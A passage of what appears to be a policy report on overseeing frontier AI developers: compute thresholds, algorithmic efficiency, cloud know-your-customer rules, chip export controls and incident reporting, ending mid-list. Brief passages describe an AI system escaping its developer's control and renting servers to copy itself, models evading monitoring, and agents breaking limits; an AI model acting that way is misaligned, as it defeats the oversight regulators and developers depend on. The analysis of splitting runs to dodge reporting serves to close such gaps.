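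Reinforcement learning can push a model near the threshold over it. Suppose the example model generates 2 trillion tokens of attempts during reinforcement learning. Generating them takes about 4 × 10^24 operations, at two per parameter for each token, and training on them takes another 1.2 × 10^25, at six. This brings the total to 1.06 × 10^26, which makes the model a frontier model under California's definition even though its size hasn't changed. The developer can't claim this was unexpected, because the definition also covers anyone who has begun training a model and intends to use that much compute.

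Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For the example model, a third is 3 × 10^25 operations. As in New York, someone who only removes the safeguards would fall well short of the threshold.

### The European notice

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules for general-purpose models only to those with "systemic risk", meaning dangers that come with the most advanced capabilities and could spread widely across the EU.

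1. The Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", on a par with the most advanced models or beyond them, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 operations.
2. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will. The guidelines tell providers to estimate the total before the main run starts. The developer in the example would therefore owe its notice about four months before pretraining ended.
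3. The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model meets the condition. In practice this is mostly the compute total and an account of how the provider reached it.
4. The provider may add arguments that this model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds them insufficient, the classification stands.
5. The Commission can also designate a model itself, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It may do so when a provider has failed to notify, or when a model below the threshold looks just as capable. The criteria include the model's size and data, its test results, its autonomy and its number of users. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

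The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to trade secrets. It doesn't require the Commission to publish a count of the notices. A model whose provider rebutted the presumption would not appear on the list, so an outsider couldn't use the list to work out how many companies had filed or how often the Commission accepted their rebuttals.

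The notice contains little information, but it leads to heavier obligations. A provider of a systemic-risk model must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission can also designate a dangerous model that falls below 10^25, so a badly placed threshold matters less in Europe than in America. But the Commission must first learn about the model, and the notice is the main way it would. A company that trains a model only for its own staff may not have to send one, since the Act defines a provider as someone who puts a model on the market or into service.

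### The American order and the unfinished survey

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, introduced the 10^26 threshold that the states later adopted. It used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law on industrial supply, to make companies report to the federal government if they were training a model above the threshold or planning to. They had to describe the training and how they protected it from attack. They also had to report who owned and held the model's weights, how they secured the weights, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which people try to bring out dangerous behaviour.

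The order set two other thresholds. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as genomes, the threshold was 10^23 operations. This threshold, a thousand times lower, was sensible for narrow models that could be dangerous in one field but useless for most other work. Owners of computing clusters also had to report if the cluster could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days.

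In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed turning the order into a quarterly survey. Companies would report any training run above 10^26 operations, or any cluster above the limit, that they were working on or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then send them questions, which they would have 30 days to answer. The questions would cover the same subjects as the order, along with anything else about the model's safety and reliability or its risks to national security. The bureau expected no more than 15 companies to pass the thresholds.

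President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had finished the rule. The survey was the most informative compute notification any government had designed, but also the easiest to cancel, because it rested on one president's instruction. The European and Californian thresholds take much longer to change, which makes them more stable but is a drawback when the number needs updating.

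### What the two notices would tell a regulator

| Question | EU notice | Proposed US survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who is building or running it? | The provider | The company, whoever owns or holds the weights, and owners of very large clusters |
| What can it do? | Training compute; evidence on capabilities if the provider contests the classification | Red-team results |
| Where do people use it? | Nothing | Nothing specific |
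| What protects it? | Nothing | Physical and cyber security of training and weights; safety measures |
| What has gone wrong? | Nothing | Nothing, unless the bureau asked |
| What comes next? | The model now in training or about to start | Runs and clusters planned for the next six months |

The EU notification and the American survey both give notice of a model before it exists, which none of the registries did. The EU notice may come earlier, since it depends on the provider's plans rather than a fixed reporting schedule. The American survey is stronger in nearly every other respect. Its questions on weight security are particularly useful, because outsiders can rarely learn from a public release how well a company protects its computers.

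Neither requirement would have brought the pathogen discovery to officials' attention quickly. The Commission could have known about the model before training began, but the evaluators' finding would not have triggered a second notice. Under the American survey, if the discovery came just after the company had answered one quarter's questions, the company might not have had to report it for about three months. That is no faster than California's quarterly summary, although the survey answers would at least have included the test results.

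### How quickly a fixed line goes out of date

All these rules assume that a dangerous model needs a very large training run. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, gave reason to doubt that 10^26 operations is still the right threshold. He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, used fewer operations than that.

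*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report by IT之家, says McCandlish warned that a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs alone could miss capable models. He said the threshold had already left an incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, outside the rules. Laboratories normally keep their training compute secret from competitors. McCandlish accepted that publishing the figures had a downside, but thought the issue had become too important to stay silent about.

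A commenter in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that the word "most" in the disclosure leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to be above the compute threshold. If one of them is, the company remains a frontier developer under Californian law and still has to publish a safety framework. But the law's release reports and incident rules concern frontier models, which exclude any Claude model below the threshold, however capable it may be. The same discussion reports McCandlish's clarification that the figures include reinforcement learning and other later training, so those stages don't add uncounted operations.

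The main cause is better algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast they improve. They first combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then described a model's capability, *C*, as a function of its training compute, *F*:

*C* = *k* ln *F* + *b*

Here *k* is how much capability increases with extra compute, and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. The researchers found *k* by comparing small and large models from the same family, which Meta had trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed level of capability therefore falls each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

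Applied to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today, the estimate gives the following.

| Annual efficiency gain | Needed after one year | Needed after two years |
|---|---|---|
| None (low end of the range) | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Sixfold (central estimate) | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| Fiftyfold (high end of the range) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 |

On the central estimate, the compute needed to match a model trained today with 10^26 operations falls below the American threshold almost immediately and below the European threshold after about fifteen months. A developer that always stops just short of 10^26 operations gets a model next year that would take 6 × 10^26 operations to train today, and in two years gets one that would take 3.6 × 10^27.

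The range in the table is very wide because only three model families had enough data, and their results differed. Two showed gains of fourfold and fivefold a year, and the third showed twentyfold, which Ho and colleagues found suspicious. The second year's figure also deserves less trust than the first. Davidson (2026) notes in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a technique saves 10% at 10^20 operations but makes a run at 10^25 four times as efficient. If many techniques behave this way, efficiency gains weaken as runs get smaller, and the required compute falls by less than six times six over the two years. Even at threefold a year, the compute needed for a model at the American threshold would fall below the European one in a little over two years.

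### Capability that the count leaves out

Distillation is the easiest way to stay under a compute threshold. A developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a large "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability with far less compute. Suppose the student has 100 billion active parameters and trains on 10 trillion tokens, 1 trillion of them written by a teacher with 1 trillion active parameters. Training the student takes 6 × 10^24 operations. The EU also counts the compute used to generate synthetic data, which adds 2 × 10^24, but the total of 8 × 10^24 is still below the EU threshold. The student would cross it only if the rules also counted some of the compute used to train the teacher.

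Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because the compute used in the final training run is a poor guide to where a model's ability came from. New York's legislature tried to close the gap in the version of the RAISE Act that it first passed in 2025, which covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. This was a good idea, but the distilled model's developer may be an outsider who bought the frontier model's outputs through an ordinary account and doesn't know how much compute was used to train that model.

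Reinforcement learning is less of a loophole because both the EU and California count its compute, but it can change a model a great deal after the first notice. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) gives figures from Kaplan's article for three successive models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. They had nearly the same pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Yet they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 137 and its reasoning model o3 scored 149, even though GPT-4.5 had the better pretraining result. The test settings varied, so small differences mean little, but a gap of twelve points is harder to dismiss. A regulator notified only before pretraining would have missed that gap.

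No threshold counts run-time compute, which is used when people run the finished model. A model can work on a problem for longer, or thousands of copies can try different approaches. Suppose 10,000 copies of the example model each write a million tokens of reasoning. Together they use about 2 × 10^22 operations, or 0.02% of the American threshold. This might solve a problem that a single quick answer never would, without changing the training total. Adding run-time compute to that total wouldn't help much, since a popular chatbot would use far more of it answering everyday questions. A regulator would need to know what the strongest model can do with a large compute budget, and who can afford one.

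### Moving the line

Since June 2026, IT之家 reports, Anthropic has recommended lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 operations. This would add fairly little burden, because companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe already have to know whether they have passed that figure, and the states' $500 million revenue test would still exempt small companies from the heavier duties. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he believes it trains more efficiently and so has more models between 10^25 and 10^26 operations. Outsiders cannot check this because other companies keep their figures secret. If training efficiency improves sixfold a year, the tenfold cut would offset only about fifteen months of progress.

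Legislators could instead index the threshold so that it falls each year without a new vote. A threshold that started at 10^26 operations and fell sixfold a year would be about 4.6 × 10^23 after three years. If the chips in the earlier example rent for $2 an hour, a run of 10^26 operations costs around $140 million. The indexed threshold would cover runs costing around $640,000, which university groups and start-ups that nobody had meant to regulate could afford. Estimates of the rate also range from one to fifty, so any formula written into law would be largely a guess.

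The text of California's vetoed SB 1047 in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* covered some fine-tuned models only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. It raised the dollar amounts in its definition each year with inflation, even though the price of a given capability was falling.

Letting an official adjust the threshold would be more practical than using a formula. In the EU, the Commission has that power, subject to a veto by the European Parliament or member governments, and the Act names algorithmic improvements as a reason to use it. In California, by contrast, legislators responded to objections to SB 53 by dropping foundation models below the compute threshold from the bill and removing the attorney general's power to adjust who counts as a large developer, according to an analysis by the California Assembly. Keeping the threshold fixed helped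 the bill win support, because industry could accept a threshold it knew in advance but not one that a regulator could change.

### Triggers based on capability

A more direct rule would base the duty to notify on what a model can do. A developer might have to notify the regulator when a model passes a set score on a test of cyberattack skills, whatever its training compute. Distilled models would then face the same threshold as other models, and developers of large but harmless models would not have to notify.

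A test result arrives after much of the training is over, and it can be hard to trust because the developer usually runs the test. Kolt and colleagues' concern about discouraging rigorous testing also applies here. Good tests are expensive, and scores can change with the tools and time that testers allow.

Pretraining loss looks like a compromise, since developers can track it during training. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on loss, and commit not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan welcomed the proposal but doubted that loss alone could set a limit, and the Sonnet models show why. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan also worries that capping only pretraining would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could bring its own alignment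 problems. Companies also measure loss on different collections of text, so their results aren't comparable. Anthropic would rather combine tests of the finished model with measures of how well it can evade monitoring and how much AI contributes to building its successor, and let independent evaluators inside companies to check.

That list of tests is reasonable for deciding how closely to supervise a company, but it is a poor way to identify which companies to supervise, because someone would have to run every test on every candidate.

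### Triggers based on the developer

Another option is to apply the duties to any company that spends enough on AI, rather than to individual models. The rules would then cover the company's distilled models, its reinforcement learning and the systems it never releases from the start.

The states already do half of this by tying their heavier duties to training compute. Those duties fall on large frontier developers, and a company can enter that group only by training, or starting to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. The revenue test for "large" developers only narrows the group. An earlier California Assembly analysis shows that legislators added it to spare smaller start-ups. A high-revenue company that kept every model below the compute threshold would have no duties under California's law.

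The biggest laboratories would easily meet a spending threshold. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the rental price above, $10 billion would pay for about 70 runs of 10^26 operations. Most of the money surely goes to serving customers and running experiments, so a rule triggered by a single huge run covers only a small part of what such a company does.

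Some proposals would use several measures of size. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative in the state attorney general's files, lists a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, $500 million in annual research spending or revenue, 500 AI staff, and a training run above 10^26. It also has a separate capability requirement. In November, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommended baseline standards for all AI companies.

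Once a company is covered by the rules, a regulator could ask how it uses all its compute. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log every workload, with the chip-hours, the model and the purpose, so that an auditor could see how much compute went to making AI more capable. They concede that their basic version would not withstand a determined effort to cheat, and argue that stronger auditing could reduce the error to about 6%. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a company-wide breakdown of compute among its suggested public measures. A regulator would learn far more from a full log than from a notice about one run, but the log would also be a record of the company's research strategy, which would be valuable to rivals.

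Developer triggers may miss a small team that uses a clever method to build something dangerous before it looks large on any measure. They also catch companies with huge AI budgets but unremarkable models. A bank that spends $500 million a year on AI research probably doesn't need to file a plan for handling a loss of control over its AI. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early decisions that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. This is probably right, since the state will learn less about each company it leaves out.

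### Compute as a first filter

The case for using compute is modest but still good. People can count operations without agreeing on what makes a model dangerous. The developer already has the number because it has to book the chips, so it can give an estimate before training starts, when there is no model to test for capabilities. At 10^26 operations, the cost of a run keeps almost every university and start-up out of scope, which explains why people who dislike regulation can accept such a rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which informed SB 53, favoured training compute among cost-based thresholds but recommended that legislators combine it with other measures.

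Efficiency gains weaken a compute threshold less if it only has to identify the next major advance in capability. A developer with better algorithms can build last year's model with less compute, but it can also use the compute it saves to train a larger model, and the most capable systems may well continue to need the largest training runs. In the LessWrong discussion, backslashN feared that agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters were close to failing, since smaller, unmonitored clusters might soon be enough. A commenter replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and that matching Anthropic's strongest models might still take 10^26 operations or more.

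For a regulator worried about pathogens, though, last year's frontier models may be dangerous enough. The helpful model in the earlier example is no safer once a better one exists. A compute threshold can give early notice of the first model to reach such an ability, but it gets steadily worse at finding the later models that reach it.

The compute threshold should therefore determine which companies have to answer questions, and should have little effect on what happens next. A workable rule would keep the revenue test, lower the threshold to 10^25 FLOP and let the regulator designate any model below it, as the Commission can. A company planning to train a model above the threshold would have to send a short notice before training, along with its answers to the 2024 survey's questions on weight security. It would send test results as soon as it had them, and update them if reinforcement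 learning or a new way of running the model changed them substantially. After the first filing, these duties would cover all the company's models, including distilled ones.

Even then, the filter would depend on developers declaring their training runs. A developer could avoid it by not declaring a run, unless the chips' owner noticed the run.

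## Customer identification by cloud providers

Many AI developers rent their chips from a cloud provider, which keeps records of how much computing each customer uses and who pays for it. A know-your-customer (KYC) rule would give a government access to some of those records. The government could use them to confirm what a developer had declared about its training compute, or to find a developer that had declared nothing. The US Commerce Department proposed such a rule in 2024 but apparently never finished it. In November 2026 it adopted a narrower one, aimed mainly at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries.

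### The banking model

Banks have to check who their customers are because money launderers and terrorists need bank accounts. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed giving cloud providers similar duties.

| What a bank does | What a cloud provider would do |
|---|---|
| Verifies a customer's identity and finds out who owns it | Checks the company's registration, its directors, and anyone who controls it or owns at least 25% |
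| Keeps records | Records each large sale of computing, and each refusal |
| Watches for large or unusual transactions | Watches for customers nearing a compute threshold, or using chips in ways that don't fit their stated purpose |
| Reports suspicious activity to the Treasury | Reports customers who match a "high-risk" profile that the government has set |
| Refuses or closes an account | Withholds or suspends computing |

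The full checks would apply only to customers who used about as much computing as it took to train the leading models of 2023. GPT-4, one of those models, cost an estimated $50 million to train. Egan and Heim preferred this to banning Chinese customers, partly because a provider can cut off rented computing at any time, while a government loses control of a chip once it is exported.

The banking precedent also contains some warnings. American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules for more than a decade, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so people avoided the rule by splitting large sums into smaller ones, a practice called structuring that is now a crime. Compliance cost American financial institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022, which is a good reason to check a few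 very large computing customers thoroughly and leave the rest alone.

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, widened the idea by giving providers four roles:

- securers, who protect models and data centres against theft and attack;
- record keepers, who store information about which customers used how much computing;
- verifiers, who check customers' identities and some facts about their work;
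- enforcers, who limit or cut off computing for customers that break the rules.

Cloud providers could keep customer records, check identities and refuse service, much as airlines do with passengers. Record keeping is the easiest of these roles because it mostly uses billing data. Enforcement is more delicate because Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell computing to AI companies that they also compete with. A government should therefore decide which customers to cut off.

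### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

The American proposal began as a cybersecurity measure. Foreign hackers were renting American servers, attacking from them, and moving to new ones before investigators arrived. On 19 January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring companies that rent out computing, known as infrastructure as a service (IaaS) providers, to check the identity of their foreign customers. President Biden's 2023 order on AI expanded the proposal to include reports on large training runs.

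The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined the two orders in one proposed rule.

1. The provider collects each new customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, internet addresses, and means and source of payment.
2. If the customer is foreign, or a foreigner controls it or owns at least 25% of it, the provider verifies those identities. It can choose its own method, as long as it ends up with a reasonable belief about who they are.
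3. The provider keeps the records for two years after the customer closes or last uses the account.
4. Every year, the provider certifies to Commerce that its programme complies, and states how often it failed to verify a foreign customer.
5. The provider reports to Commerce when it knows, or has reason to know, that a foreign customer could use its computers to train a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks.

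The report on a training run would have had to include the customer's identifying details and the fact that the run existed, but nothing about the model's abilities or safeguards. Commerce left the technical definition of a reportable model to later notices, which could include a compute threshold.

The proposal also covered foreign resellers, who buy computing from an American provider and sell it on. They would have had to run the same identity checks and pass on reports of training runs. A provider that learned a reseller was not running the checks would have had 30 days to end the relationship. The proposal would have let Commerce bar or restrict accounts linked to a foreign person or country with a record of abusing American servers. Violations could have brought civil or criminal penalties.

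A provider could apply for an exemption from the identity checks by showing that it followed good security practices for deterring abuse. The exemption doesn't seem to have covered the reporting of training runs. Some commenters on an earlier notice opposed any exemptions because they thought exemptions would defeat the purpose of the rule.

Industry's objections were mostly about cost and effectiveness. Most respondents to the earlier notice, in 2021, expected a burden on providers. Some predicted that skilled hackers would get past the checks, and others that foreign customers would take their business to other countries. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, supported the goal in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) but argued that flaws in the proposals would make them ineffective.

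The argument about evasion is stronger for hacking than for AI training. A hacker may need one cheap server for a week and can pay with a stolen card. Someone who wants thousands of chips for three months usually has to negotiate with a sales team that will want to know who is paying. The cost argument is strong, though, because the proposal covered nearly every kind of rented computing, including free trials. Commerce estimated that it would affect between 25 and 1,837 companies. The upper estimate includes every telecommunications reseller in the country.

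In January 2025, President Trump revoked the Biden order that was the basis for the reports on AI training and the duties on resellers. The identity checks rest on Trump's own 2021 order, which the Bureau of Industry and Security lists among the orders behind its work on technology security. A March 2025 copy of AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* lists the proposal as not enacted, and Commerce does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn it since.

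The proposal would have left out American developers even if Commerce had finished it. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify any customer, American or foreign, who rented enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, and to be able to shut down that customer's work.

### Remote access to American chips

American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced AI chips, but for years the controls did not stop those companies from renting the same chips in another country. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decided in 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud did not count as an export, and confirmed this in 2014.

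Members of Congress have tried several times to change this. A House bill of July 2023 would have banned remote use of controlled chips from China or Macau. The House passed another bill, the Remote Access Security Act, in 2024, but the Senate did not act on it before the session ended. The Cloud Security Act, which two members introduced in June 2026, is much milder. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reports that it would let cloud companies tell Commerce voluntarily when they suspect misuse. The bill does not appear to have become law.

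The Commerce Department then acted without Congress. Its Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, with comments open until January. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will supply a significant amount of computing to a company with its headquarters, or its ultimate parent's headquarters, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data centre that already has the chips needs a licence before it takes on such a customer. One that was already serving such a customer has 90 days to get a licence.

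Data centres and chip exporters must investigate who owns their customers, which is effectively a know-your-customer (KYC) duty. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) describes a case that shows why checking the name on a contract may not be enough. The New York Times had reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on behalf of the Chinese technology group Alibaba. Malaysia's government is preparing an advisory for data-centre operators.

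The threshold is fairly low. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts it at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 has about 15,800 units, so the limit is around 760 of these chips. If each chip performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, as assumed for the example run in the previous section, 760 chips would need about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26.

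American security officials want cloud providers to check who is renting from them, at least for Chinese customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the Treasury and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcoming the rule.

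The rule would help a regulator of catastrophic risk less than its scope suggests, because it depends mainly on the customer's nationality. A Canadian start-up could rent 30,000 chips in Norway to train a dangerous model without triggering the new check on the data centre. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops or posts on social media. To rely on this exemption, a data centre has to find out what its customer is doing with the chips, which is much harder than identifying the customer.

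The EU has no close equivalent. Its AI Act places duties mainly on the companies that supply or use AI systems and models, and does not require cloud providers to identify the customers who train models on their computers.

### What a provider can observe

A cloud provider bills by the hour, so it has to know which chips a customer is using and for how long. It also knows how many chips it has wired together, where the payments come from, and which internet addresses the customer connects from. It can usually measure the traffic between machines. Training a large model keeps thousands of chips exchanging updates, while running a finished model for users tends to involve many smaller groups of chips. Heim and colleagues think providers could probably use this information to tell training from other work and estimate its size.

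The provider can't normally see the training data, code or what the finished model can do. Some providers offer "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look. A provider can ask what the customer intends to do, but two runs of equal size look much the same from outside, even if one is for a coding assistant and the other includes a large collection of virology papers. Heim and colleagues hope that confidential computing will eventually let customers prove particular facts, such as whether they ran a certain safety test, without revealing anything else, but providers can't offer this yet.

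A cloud provider may know about a training run before it starts, because large clusters are scarce enough that customers have to book them well ahead. A provider's report at that stage would come even earlier than most of the compute notifications that developers send.

### From operations to chip-hours

Providers count chip-hours and regulators count operations, so a KYC threshold needs a conversion:

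chip-hours = operations ÷ (useful operations per second per chip × 3,600)

A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second performs 1.44 × 10^18 per hour. A run of 10^26 operations would therefore take about 69 million chip-hours, or about 96 days on 30,000 chips. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50% and 80% of a threshold. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, the warnings would come on days 48 and 77.

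The speed in this example is an assumption. A provider would also have to assume a speed, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and how much depends on the customer's software. If the chips performed only 3 × 10^14 useful operations per second, the same 69 million chip-hours would yield 7.5 × 10^25 operations, below the American states' threshold. At 5 × 10^14 per second, they would yield 1.25 × 10^26.

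Experiments are a bigger source of error. Developers test many ideas before and during the main training run, and Egan and Heim note that total compute use could be two to four times the training compute. A customer billed for 69 million chip-hours may therefore have trained a model with only 2.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^25 operations. This error does little harm if passing the threshold only leads to a telephone call, but it would matter a great deal if the provider had to cut the customer off.

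### Splitting the work

A developer can do the computing equivalent of structuring by dividing a run of 10^26 operations among several accounts or providers to hide it.

| Arrangement | What each provider can observe | Does a total of 10^26 operations trigger a report? |
|---|---|---|
| One provider, one account | 30,000 chips for 96 days; 10^26 operations | Yes |
| One provider, five accounts at once | Five customers, each with 6,000 chips and 2 × 10^25 operations | Only if the provider connects the accounts |
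| Five providers at once | 6,000 chips for 96 days; 2 × 10^25 operations | Only if someone combines the providers' records |
| Five providers in turn | 30,000 chips for 19 days; 2 × 10^25 operations | Only if someone combines the providers' records |
| Twelve providers at once | 2,500 chips for 96 days; about 8 × 10^24 operations | Only if someone combines the providers' records |

Using many providers at once is technically awkward. Chips working on the same model have to exchange huge amounts of data, and connections between distant data centres are slower than those inside one building. Developers can reduce the traffic, but this usually reduces efficiency somewhat. Generating synthetic data, or the attempts at tasks used in reinforcement learning, is much easier to divide because copies of the model can work independently.

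Using the providers in turn avoids the problem of slow connections. The developer trains on one provider's cluster for 19 days, then copies the partly trained model to the next provider and continues training there. No provider records more than a fifth of the total, but each supplies a cluster of 30,000 chips, which very few customers need. A KYC rule should therefore also flag large clusters, regardless of total use. A limit of 5,000 connected chips would flag every arrangement in the table except the one with twelve providers.

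The November rule already works roughly this way, since it limits capacity rather than accumulated use. A cluster of 30,000 H100s is about 40 times its threshold. The rule also treats data centres as one if their operators have networked them to share work.

The other remedy is to combine providers' records. Egan and Heim would like providers to compare customers, although competitors that share such information may run into antitrust law. They suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. It would be simpler for every provider to report its largest customers to one government office, which could add up the totals. The office would still need to check ownership, because several companies with different names could belong to the same people.

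### Developers a regulator does not know about

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are most useful for finding a developer that registries and compute notifications have missed. If that developer rented its chips, the cloud provider would have its name, its owners and the size of its order, and the regulator could start asking questions before the model existed.

Identity checks might also help if an AI system escaped its developer's control. Such a system could try to rent computers to run copies of itself, and Egan and Heim suggest checking that every customer is a genuine legal entity. This wouldn't stop a system that had a human accomplice or a stolen identity, but few other proposals apply a routine commercial check directly to loss of control.

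KYC adds much less for the best-known laboratories. Google and Meta own data centres, and other large developers have close partnerships with cloud companies or lease entire sites. Regulators already know who they are. Heim and colleagues would treat a company's use of its own chips like a customer's, so that a laboratory couldn't escape the rules by calling its use internal. But the company would then be reporting on itself, and KYC is useful mainly because it gives regulators a second source of information. A landlord who supplies only the building and electricity may know how much power the site draws but very little about what the chips are doing.

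A cloud provider's records are still useful when a known laboratory rents its chips. If a developer reported a training run of 9 × 10^25 operations, but its provider had supplied a single cluster for long enough to perform 2 × 10^26, the regulator would have good reason to ask for an explanation. The check would be weaker for a company that also ran thousands of experiments and served millions of users on the same machines. The records also would not show what a model could do, so in the pathogen example, the evaluators' discovery would not change them.

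Small jobs are a more serious gap, because running a stolen or downloaded model takes far less computing than training one. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model fill a terabyte, which fits in the memory of two servers with eight H100s each. Renting those 16 chips at $2 per chip-hour would cost $32 an hour, and no sensible threshold would flag the rental. Training a specialised biological model can also be a small job. At 10^23 operations, the threshold Biden's order used for such models, it takes about 69,000 chip-hours, or a month on 100 chips. Egan and Heim accept that their scheme would miss models like this, and argue that a threshold low enough to catch them would mean collecting too much information to be useful.

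The 2024 proposal was better suited to small jobs because it set no minimum size for identity checks. It would not have warned anyone that a foreign customer was running a stolen model. But if investigators traced an attack to a particular server, they could have asked the provider for the customer's verified name within two years of the account's last use. That would have helped catch the people responsible, though possibly after the damage was done.

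### Privacy and competitiveness

Customers have good reasons to want privacy from their cloud provider. Their data may include medical records or trade secrets, and many providers also compete with them. Defenders of KYC reply that the provider needs only the information it already collects for billing and some ownership details that companies routinely give their banks. This is a fair answer for a scheme limited to a few dozen very large customers, most of them companies. It was much less convincing for the 2024 proposal, which would have collected personal details from everyone who rented a server, including Americans, to work out which of them were foreign.

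The profiles of high-risk customers deserve more scrutiny than the identity checks. Egan and Heim suggest that a provider might consider whether a company's senior managers have current ties to research institutions in a country of concern, or whether large amounts of data go there. Either could apply to an ordinary university collaboration. Unclear funding, or an order much larger than current frontier models need, would be a better reason for a report because they concern the project rather than where its staff have worked.

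The competitiveness objection is that customers who dislike the checks will move to providers in other countries. American providers would lose business, and the regulator would lose sight of the customers it most wants to watch. Egan and Heim recommend addressing this with a common international standard, modelled on the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering rules. They also warned that a blanket ban on Chinese customers could push China to concentrate on its own chips and cloud services. That is a reasonable worry about the November rule too, although the rule allows case-by-case licences.

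The November rule applies to advanced chips under American control wherever they are, so a customer can't avoid it by moving from a data centre in Virginia to one in Johor. Commerce could use the same method for a safety rule, by making the sale of large numbers of chips conditional on the buyer reporting any customer, of any nationality, who rents a cluster big enough to train a frontier model. Foreign governments would probably resent Washington collecting that information about their companies, and would have more reason to cooperate if the reports went to their own regulators first.

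## Incident reporting rules

A cloud provider's records can help a regulator identify a developer, but they won't show that the developer's model broke out of a test or helped someone plan an attack. The regulator usually learns of such events only if somebody reports them. California, New York, Illinois and the EU require frontier developers to report some of these events, and US federal agencies published voluntary guidance in October 2026. The laws and guidance differ most in how they define an incident. The state laws mostly require a report only after someone is hurt, while the federal guidance covers cases where an AI agent breaks its limits, even if no harm follows.

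### The definition that three states share

California's law has applied since January 2026. New York's law and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three laws and presents incident reporting as one of their main elements, along with transparency and safety frameworks.

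All three require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", a term they define identically. It covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or changing or copying them without permission, if this results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
- loss of control of a frontier model, if this causes death or bodily injury;
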